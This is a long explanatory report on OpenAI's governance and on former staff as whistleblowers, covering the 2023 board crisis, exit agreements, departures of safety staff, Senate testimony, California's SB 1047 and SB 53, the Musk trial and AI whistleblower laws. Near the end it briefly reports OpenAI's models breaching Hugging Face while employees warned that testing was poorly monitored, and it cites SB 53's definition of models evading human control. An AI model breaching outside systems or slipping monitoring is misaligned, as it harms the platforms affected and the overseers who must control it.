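By Sunday, Murati was trying to bring Altman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, although she had supplied most of the evidence against him. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced a new subsidiary for Altman and Brockman to run.

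On Monday an open letter began to circulate among staff. It called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said the signatories might leave for the new subsidiary, where Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job. They would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, two new independent directors took over and Altman and Brockman returned (Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That is 97% of the workforce, compared with the roughly 6% of Google's workforce that signed the petition against Project Maven. The Associated Press cautioned that it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

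Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

### Why the staff sided with Altman

Some of the signatories were surely loyal to Altman. He had led the company through the success of ChatGPT, and many had chosen to work for him. He and Brockman may also have encouraged this loyalty, since McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". But loyalty does not explain why Sutskever signed or why Murati changed sides. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites an account in which Murati had told staff that year that she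 was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

Many employees also stood to lose money. They were about to sell shares to a group of investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages when the board acted. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was on again once Altman returned, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more. If the 770 employees had sold the full $1 billion of stock, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. The true average was probably lower because former staff and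 other investors could sell too, and recent recruits would have had little to sell.

Employees could have signed the same letter out of fear that the company would collapse, without any greed or affection for Altman. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. An employee who would have been happy to stay under a new chief executive would not want to stay at a company that everyone else was leaving, so each new signature gave the remaining employees another reason to sign, much as in a bank run. As in Granovetter's threshold model, the last hundred people to sign may have cared little about who ran the company.

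The board's silence made all of this worse. Staff had to decide whether to trust the directors, most of whom they rarely saw, over a chief executive they knew, and the directors had offered one sentence of explanation. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Publishing the memo might have exposed Murati as its main source on the day she took over the company. It would also have invited questions about claims that nobody had checked. The directors could have investigated first and published a few confirmed examples, but it was too late for that once they faced the revolt.

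These explanations are hard to separate. If money had been the main motive, staff with few shares should have been less likely to sign, but only 23 people did not sign, which is too few to show much difference between groups. The company's collapse would also have made the shares worthless, so employees who feared a collapse also feared losing money. Most likely, nearly everyone signed because of the share sale and the fear of collapse, and the board's silence left them little reason to refuse. Loyalty probably mattered most among the first to sign, who could not yet follow the majority.

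The letter was weak evidence about whether Altman had misled the board. Most employees had not seen his dealings with the directors, and someone worried about their job or shares would have signed either way. Signing also carried little risk. If the board gave way, the share sale could go ahead, and if it refused, Microsoft had jobs for the signatories. By contrast, some Google engineers gave up their jobs to protest Maven.

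### When staff overrule a check on management

Hirschman's point that managers listen to people they might lose also applies to directors. The OpenAI letter was more effective than any of the Google protests, but it reversed a decision by the board, whose job was to supervise management. The board kept its legal power to dismiss Altman throughout, but it could not run OpenAI without staff, and Microsoft's offer meant the staff could leave together. The independent directors had no shares, which protected their judgement from the profit motive, but they still depended on employees and investors who did.

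The staff revolt either disabled a useful check or corrected a serious mistake, depending on whether the directors were right about Altman. In either case, a later board that wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive would have reason to expect another revolt. Regulators should not assume that a power written into a company's charter will still work when employees and investors oppose its use. A board might be more likely to succeed if it first investigated thoroughly and told staff what it had found, though nobody has tested this at a frontier developer.

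### The outside review and the former directors' replies

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not the full report.

According to the summary, the old board had acted within its powers and described its reasons accurately. It had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It had also acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, highlighted the finding that the directors had not realised that dismissing him would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not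 mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

The review supports the criticism of the process, and Sutskever agreed under oath that it had been rushed, which he blamed on the directors' inexperience. The review does much less to clear Altman. The old board needed only good reason to lose confidence in him, not proof that his conduct required dismissal. The summary includes no finding on whether he had lied to the directors. The review found that the dismissal was about trust, but trust matters to safety because a board that cannot believe what the chief executive tells it cannot check whether products are safe. Taylor and Summers, who chaired the committee, had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, although Sutskever said that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

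Toner and McCauley replied publicly in May 2024. Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it outright. She said he had an innocent explanation for each incident, but the incidents together left the directors unable to believe him. In *The Economist*, she and McCauley concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. Taylor and Summers rejected their account, cited the WilmerHale review and said they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their own contact with him is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous board.

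Musk's lawsuit later put much of this evidence before a jury. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, but the jury found for the company, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). The case did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, because the court did not have to decide that question.

### Leike's resignation

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Jan Leike followed him within days. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever made no public accusation when he resigned, and he founded Safe Superintelligence that year. He later said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company.

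On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said it had become clear that management would not give his team the promised resources. Brockman thanked him the next day and defended the company's approach. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

Leike's resignation is stronger evidence than most, because he had led the team he said was short of resources. His complaint could also be partly checked against OpenAI's records, which would show how much computing power and how many staff the team received. But no outside body could demand those records, and no law required the company to have such a team. His move to a competitor gives some reason for caution, because he may have had a good job to go to and an interest in making OpenAI look bad. He may instead have gone where he thought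 safety research would get more support.

His post got widespread attention, but OpenAI did not restore the team. The company responded much faster to a complaint about the agreements it asked people to sign when they left.

### How the exit agreements worked

Like many start-ups, OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vests, meaning it becomes theirs in stages as they work. Employees normally think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. On the day Leike posted his criticism, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity.

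Under a letter in the departure papers, leavers had to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue over past grievances, within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, as OpenAI called its shares. But in two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

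The agreement also contained a non-disparagement clause that forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", according to Piper's article, as quoted by Willison. The clause covered opinions and criticism based on public information, whereas an ordinary confidentiality agreement protects only a company's secrets.

Another clause made the agreement itself secret, so that even admitting it existed was a breach. A former employee could break it by telling a journalist "I can't discuss that". The secrecy also misled the public, because people who don't know that a contract prevents someone from criticising a company may take that person's silence as a sign that there is nothing to criticise.

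A leaver who refused to sign the exit agreement could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Someone who signed and later broke the agreement faced the same loss. OpenAI gave leavers nothing extra for signing, since they were only keeping equity they had already earned.

The cost of speaking would also have risen if the company did well, so the agreement would have deterred criticism most strongly when OpenAI was most powerful. Suppose a researcher left with vested equity worth $2 million at the $86 billion valuation, signed the agreement, and later discovered a reason to speak out. By May 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Without dilution from new shares, the same criticism would have put nearly $20 million at risk.

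Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign, accepting the loss of his vested equity to stay free to criticise the company. This made his criticism a costly signal. Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, signed when he left in 2023 and later said he had done so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". For about a year, outsiders could easily have mistaken his silence for satisfaction with the company.

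### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman responded the day after Piper's article. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, an assurance Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, and would not do so even if they refused to sign. OpenAI may never have used the provision, but the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out, as it did with Hilton.

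Four days later, Vox published leaked documents. Two senior executives had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed the holding company's founding papers, which gave OpenAI wide power over employees' equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took these papers as a sign that he had known. His signature shows that he had approved the powers on which the threat relied, though executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

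OpenAI backed down within a week of the first article and told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them, and said it would remove the clause from its standard departure papers. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the equity he had given up, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

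OpenAI had made a promise and changed its conduct, the second and fifth levels of effect, without any action by a regulator or court. The leaked documents helped because readers could compare them with Altman's denial. It probably mattered just as much that the exit agreements affected most of the staff. Few employees worked on controlling future AI systems, but nearly all owned equity and would leave one day, and the article caused an uproar inside the company. Money may have helped unite the staff behind Altman in November, and six months later it gave them a reason to object to the agreements. OpenAI also gave up little by conceding, whereas giving Leike's team the computing power he wanted would have left less for products.

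The episode also shows the limits of an internal hotline. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI announced a hotline for staff to report concerns anonymously. For the next two months, it still threatened in its exit papers to take millions of dollars from former staff who criticised it in public.

### What the departures cost oversight

The departures continued, and Murati resigned in September. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within several months (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). The estimate is rough because he was a critic and had no official figures, but the loss was clearly large.

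The people who left could no longer object in meetings, examine a new model before its release or warn a director. Their colleagues lost allies who might have supported a complaint. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the board's new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. An employee with a complaint like Sutskever's would have had fewer people to take it to, and would have known that the last attempt had failed.

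In return, outsiders gained witnesses such as Kokotajlo and Hilton, who could speak openly after OpenAI dropped the agreements. Some of these former staff later signed a public letter about the right to warn and gave evidence to lawmakers and courts. But what former staff know soon becomes dated. A researcher who left in May 2024 could describe how the company had treated its safety team, but had no first-hand knowledge of a model it trained the following year.

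Some people who are free to speak still don't. Sutskever knew more than almost anyone about the board's decision, but he did not talk to the journalist who reconstructed it in 2025, and he described his memo in detail only when lawyers questioned him under oath. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion at the 2026 trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Whatever his reasons, a former employee with that much equity has a strong interest in the company's success, even without a contract that forbids criticism.

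## Former OpenAI staff before lawmakers, regulators and courts, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, within weeks of becoming free to criticise OpenAI, Kokotajlo and Hilton helped write an open letter about employees' right to warn the public. Over the next two years, former staff took similar complaints to senators, a governor, two attorneys general and a federal court. The officials and the court differed in how much they could force OpenAI to reveal and in what they could decide once they had that information.

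### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) argued that, without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. But they said that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover many of the risks that worried them.

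Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory who still worked at an AI company. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

One of the signatories' four requests was that companies stop using non-disparagement agreements, or threats to vested equity, to prevent criticism about risks. OpenAI had withdrawn its exit agreements the month before. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. It said it was removing them from its standard terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

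They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI pointed to its hotline, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy. These channels were mainly internal, and neither company set up the route to an independent organisation.

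The third request was for a culture of open criticism, which outsiders can hardly check. The fourth, which went furthest, was for companies to promise not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first. No leading developer publicly agreed to the fourth request. There was a reasonable case for refusing, since the employee would in practice decide whether the other channels had failed, and competitors could read anything published.

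The letter probably accounts for little of this, because OpenAI made its largest concession before the letter appeared. Kokotajlo's interview with the *New York Times*, published the same day as the letter, was more useful to a regulator because it described a specific skipped check. He said that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India, using the unreleased GPT-4, without approval from the deployment safety board. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it.

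### The SEC complaint and the senators' letters

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC. AP (2024) reported that their representatives wrote to the agency's chair on 1 July 2024, asking the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so.

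Like Haugen's lawyers, they had found a part of the dispute that fell within the SEC's authority. The agency has no expertise in testing AI models, but its lawyers can assess employment contracts. OpenAI replied that its policies safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC announced no penalty in the year that followed. It doesn't usually explain why it has not acted, but it may have found no violation or decided that OpenAI had already fixed the problem. Its leadership also changed in January 2025.

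The complaint had a clearer effect in Congress. Grassley (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He cited the complaint, the June letter and accounts by OpenAI employees in the *Washington Post*, who said the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. He asked how many times since 2023 staff had requested to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it each time. That question appears to come from the alleged requirement that staff get the company's consent before making such disclosures.

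Grassley's staff had already spoken with OpenAI's staff twice in July and requested records. But his party was in the minority, so he could not subpoena documents or testimony on his own, and OpenAI could decide how fully to answer.

Five other senators had written to Altman in July about safety and the treatment of employees. One question was about OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to the kind of work that Leike's team did. OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company. The senators still couldn't tell how much computing power Leike's team had received.

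### Insiders in the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee heard from four former AI company insiders: Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021; David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta; and William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years.

The most specific new information is in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024). Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outside evaluator testing a model through its public interface would not discover these weaknesses. Saunders could not show that anyone had stolen a model, and his knowledge was seven months old. But his account is easier to believe because the *New York Times*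 had reported in July that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the public.

Saunders also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. This claim was harder for a senator to check, because people can disagree about how rigorous a test should be. He asked for a clear point of contact in government for employees with concerns, legal protection for those who used it, and mandatory third-party testing before and after a model's release.

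The senators valued the witnesses partly as a check on what executives had told them. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, recalled Altman privately assuring him that there would be safeguards (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said that executives always seemed to have a significant financial interest in their rosy predictions, and that these witnesses did not have quite the same interest.

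The hearing gave Senators Blumenthal and Hawley new facts but probably did little to change their views. They had already proposed licensing and an independent oversight body a year earlier, and Saunders endorsed parts of their plan. Toner called for six measures, including transparency requirements, outside audits and stronger whistleblower protection. Congress ended its session in January 2025 without passing the senators' plan, and the testimony may not have persuaded most of their colleagues.

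### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature did pass a bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024, before the Right to Warn letter came out in June. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have protected employees who told the state about serious dangers, which would have met some of the letter's demands.

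OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that the federal government should regulate these risks and that a state law could slow progress and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic withheld its support until legislators amended the bill, which, among other changes, limited the state's power to seek penalties before any catastrophe happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill.

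Saunders and Kokotajlo responded to OpenAI within days in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders. They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly, and pointed out that Altman had called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. Those still at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly contradicting their employer, so they risked more than Anthropic's staff did, and their signatures were stronger evidence of sincere concern. But the group's statement offered opinions about future risks, and Newsom could have heard almost all of it from academics.

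Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also thought it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, with too little regard for how people would use it.

In his veto message, Newsom did not dispute what the former employees had said about OpenAI. Saunders's claim that the company had neglected its security had little bearing on whether the cost of training was the right way to decide which models to regulate. Newsom may also have had other reasons for the veto. Technology companies, investors and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had lobbied against the bill, and the state relies heavily on taxes from the technology industry. The veto message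 does not show how much any of this mattered. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, which includes protections for AI whistleblowers.

### Who would control OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would hold shares but no longer control the company. Musk's lawsuit was already under way, and former employees tried to take part in it.

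On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders and Rosie Campbell, asked the court in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to the case. Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quoted their argument that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission". They could also describe how managers had talked about that role to staff and recruits, which OpenAI's public documents would not show.

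Another of the twelve, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. This is a reason to think he was sincere, although he had since joined Anthropic, a competitor.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief. She was then deciding legal questions about which of Musk's claims could proceed, and she wrote that the former employees' "factual assertions" did not help with those questions. A year later, the court heard some of the same facts from Campbell under oath.

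The attorneys general of California and Delaware could use such information sooner. They supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware. In practice, its plan could go ahead only if neither objected. Less than two weeks after the twelve filed their brief, another group of former employees, academics and campaigners published an open letter against the plan, *Not For Private Gain*. They addressed it to the attorneys general and, Fortune reported, also sent it to OpenAI's board. Hinton and Mitchell signed it.

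On 5 May OpenAI gave up the central part of its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general, and it did not mention its former employees.

That June, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection of concerns about the company's leadership, safety practices and restructuring. Most of the material was already public, in press reports, court papers and statements by former staff. An official with the power to demand documents could use the collection to decide what to request, though it is not known whether either office did.

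The attorneys general announced their terms on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit would appoint the new corporation's directors and could remove them. Those directors would have to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board could stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to notify the officials of major changes to its governance.

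These terms bind the company, so they reach the fourth level of effect, further than anything else former OpenAI staff had campaigned for by then. It is much less certain that former staff brought them about, because the attorneys general did not credit them with any of the conditions. Delaware's attorney general had told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, months before the brief and the open letter. A coalition of California charities had also been lobbying, mostly about the value of the nonprofit's assets, and in September both attorneys general had written to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots.

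The former employees probably helped by making the nonprofit's control seem worth defending, since they could say it had mattered to people inside OpenAI. The open letter itself consisted mostly of legal arguments based on OpenAI's published commitments. How much the terms will change is uncertain, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board.

### Witnesses in Musk v. OpenAI

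Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. He wanted the two companies to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business (Ruwitch, 2026).

His lawyers could compel testimony from people who had said little in public. In a recorded deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the deployment safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati called this incorrect and answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Sutskever's 2023 memo had raised a similar matter, but he had not known what actually happened. The jury now heard about it from the person Altman had spoken to. It was still her word against his, but she could be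 prosecuted if she lied.

Campbell testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards products. In late 2024, she said, the company told her it was dissolving her team, which prepared for the risks of artificial general intelligence. Members could look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue the work. On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked her about the enormous computing power that AI development needs, which the company had obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice reported.

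In a trial, expert witnesses can also draw conclusions from insiders' accounts. Musk's side hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofits normally work. He said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts, and he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. OpenAI's lawyer responded that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford.

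OpenAI also had insiders on its side. One employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's plans for artificial general intelligence, according to KTVU. The testimony weakened Musk's claim to be defending OpenAI's original concern with safety, a claim that was already hard to reconcile with his ownership of a competitor.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The question was when he knew enough to sue, so jurors who believed everything Murati and Campbell said could have reached the same verdict. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The testimony informed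 the public and perhaps future regulators, but it did not change how OpenAI was governed.

### What the power to compel evidence adds

Officials without this power depend on what a company chooses to tell them, and can miss important information. In 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI after its models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not mention that, months before the breach, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Casar and 19 colleagues later learned of the warning from the *New York Times*.

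In October, after OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, the group wrote again with 11 sets of questions. Its members were in the House minority, so they had no more power to compel answers than Grassley had in 2024. If a committee had been able to demand all internal warnings about monitoring, OpenAI could not lawfully have withheld any of them.

Insider statements are more effective as evidence when they are legally compelled. Compulsion can turn a second-hand claim into first-hand testimony, and it lets former employees who signed confidentiality agreements answer questions that would be risky to answer voluntarily. It also produces records from people who never intended to be whistleblowers. For example, private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017 became evidence in Musk's case because OpenAI had to hand them over.

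But better evidence led to a binding result only where officials also had authority over the question. The SEC can issue subpoenas, but no penalty followed. The federal court compelled evidence over months, then dismissed the claims because they missed a deadline. The attorneys general could demand documents and withhold approval of a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted, and they obtained enforceable terms without a trial. The comparison is weak because there are so few cases, but the power to withhold approval seems to have mattered more than the power to question witnesses. That power might have produced similar terms even if no former employee had spoken.

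### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

A company in a lawsuit can also force others to hand over documents. In 2025 OpenAI used the Musk case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a small group that had supported both SB 1047 and SB 53.

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and said this raised questions about who was behind it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages about SB 53. He denied that Musk had funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate people working on a law it disliked.

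OpenAI's stated reason is plausible for Encode, which had chosen to take part in the case. It is weaker for the Midas Project, which had not taken part and had also criticised Musk's own AI company. The breadth of the demands also counts against OpenAI. Its lawyers needed records of donations and of contact with Musk to find out whether he was paying a group, but Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said they had asked for every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. However, litigants often begin by asking for more than they expect to get, so a broad request does not prove an intention to intimidate.

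OpenAI's request for former employees' names could expose people who spoke in confidence to a small nonprofit, whether or not OpenAI intended this. These people have none of the legal protection given to those who report to the SEC, and the nonprofit may not be able to afford a long fight to keep their names secret. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute.

Calvin and Johnston publicised the subpoenas, so OpenAI had evidently not silenced them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Any effect on sources would be much harder to see, because a former employee who decides not to call a nonprofit leaves no record.

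## Whistleblower laws for AI staff, 2025 and 2026

A former employee who talks to a small nonprofit has little legal protection, and until recently an employee who told a government agency about a dangerous model often had little more. American law mostly protects private-sector staff who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff don't involve a violation. California narrowed this gap with SB 53 in September 2025. The European Union extended its whistleblower rules to AI in August 2026, and an AI whistleblower bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

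### Dangers that break no law

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has written separate protections for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety, food processing and securities (through Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank). *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that an employee whose concern falls outside these subjects must rely on state law. California is the most important state for AI because most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

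California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of a law or regulation (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect a tester who warned the state.

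Other laws already go further. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York also protects employees who report dangers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a similar test, but only for government employees. Lawmakers who wanted to protect AI staff could therefore copy a tested standard.

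### From the Right to Warn letter to SB 53

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter had complained about this gap in June 2024. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues cited the letter in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom had requested after vetoing SB 1047. They noted that a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well as reports of illegality. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

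The letter was probably less influential than this sequence suggests. SB 1047 had also contained whistleblower protections, and SB 53 already included some while the California Report was still a draft. The letter likely helped by giving lawmakers a clear statement of the problem from people who had experienced it, which the California Report could then support with expert analysis.

An early version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, but only for reports of risks to more than 100 people. Legislators later lowered that number to 50 and removed contractors. An analysis for the California State Assembly also records that they cut the maximum penalty for companies from $10 million to $1 million, and that Anthropic supported the bill. One disappointed advocate told the San Francisco Public Press that the protections had shrunk to cover "only certain people that work in certain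 parts of an AI company".

### Who can report what, and to whom

The table compares the two Californian laws, the European rules and the main federal proposal.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Reinstatement, lost wages, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
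| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuits, legal fees, court orders before trial |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, contractors' staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Vary by country; the employer must prove that it did not retaliate |
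| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; poor responses to serious dangers; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That month LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. The law would not cover a company that built an equally capable model with less computing power.

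The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, however large.

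The law also doesn't make clear which employees it protects when they report these risks. It covers those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone with security duties or only a few people on the safety team. An employee might not know whether they are covered until a court decides, perhaps after the company has fired them.

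Other employees benefit from SB 53 less directly. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If such a company skips a test that it promised in its framework, it breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports this to the government. In 2024, skipping the same test might have broken a promise but not a law. However, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less in its framework.

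The maximum penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is $10,000, or 0.002% of $500 million, and SB 53 did not raise it. A lawsuit could cost the company far more. Under SB 53, an employee can also ask a judge to stop the retaliation before trial, which matters to someone who cannot go years without a salary.

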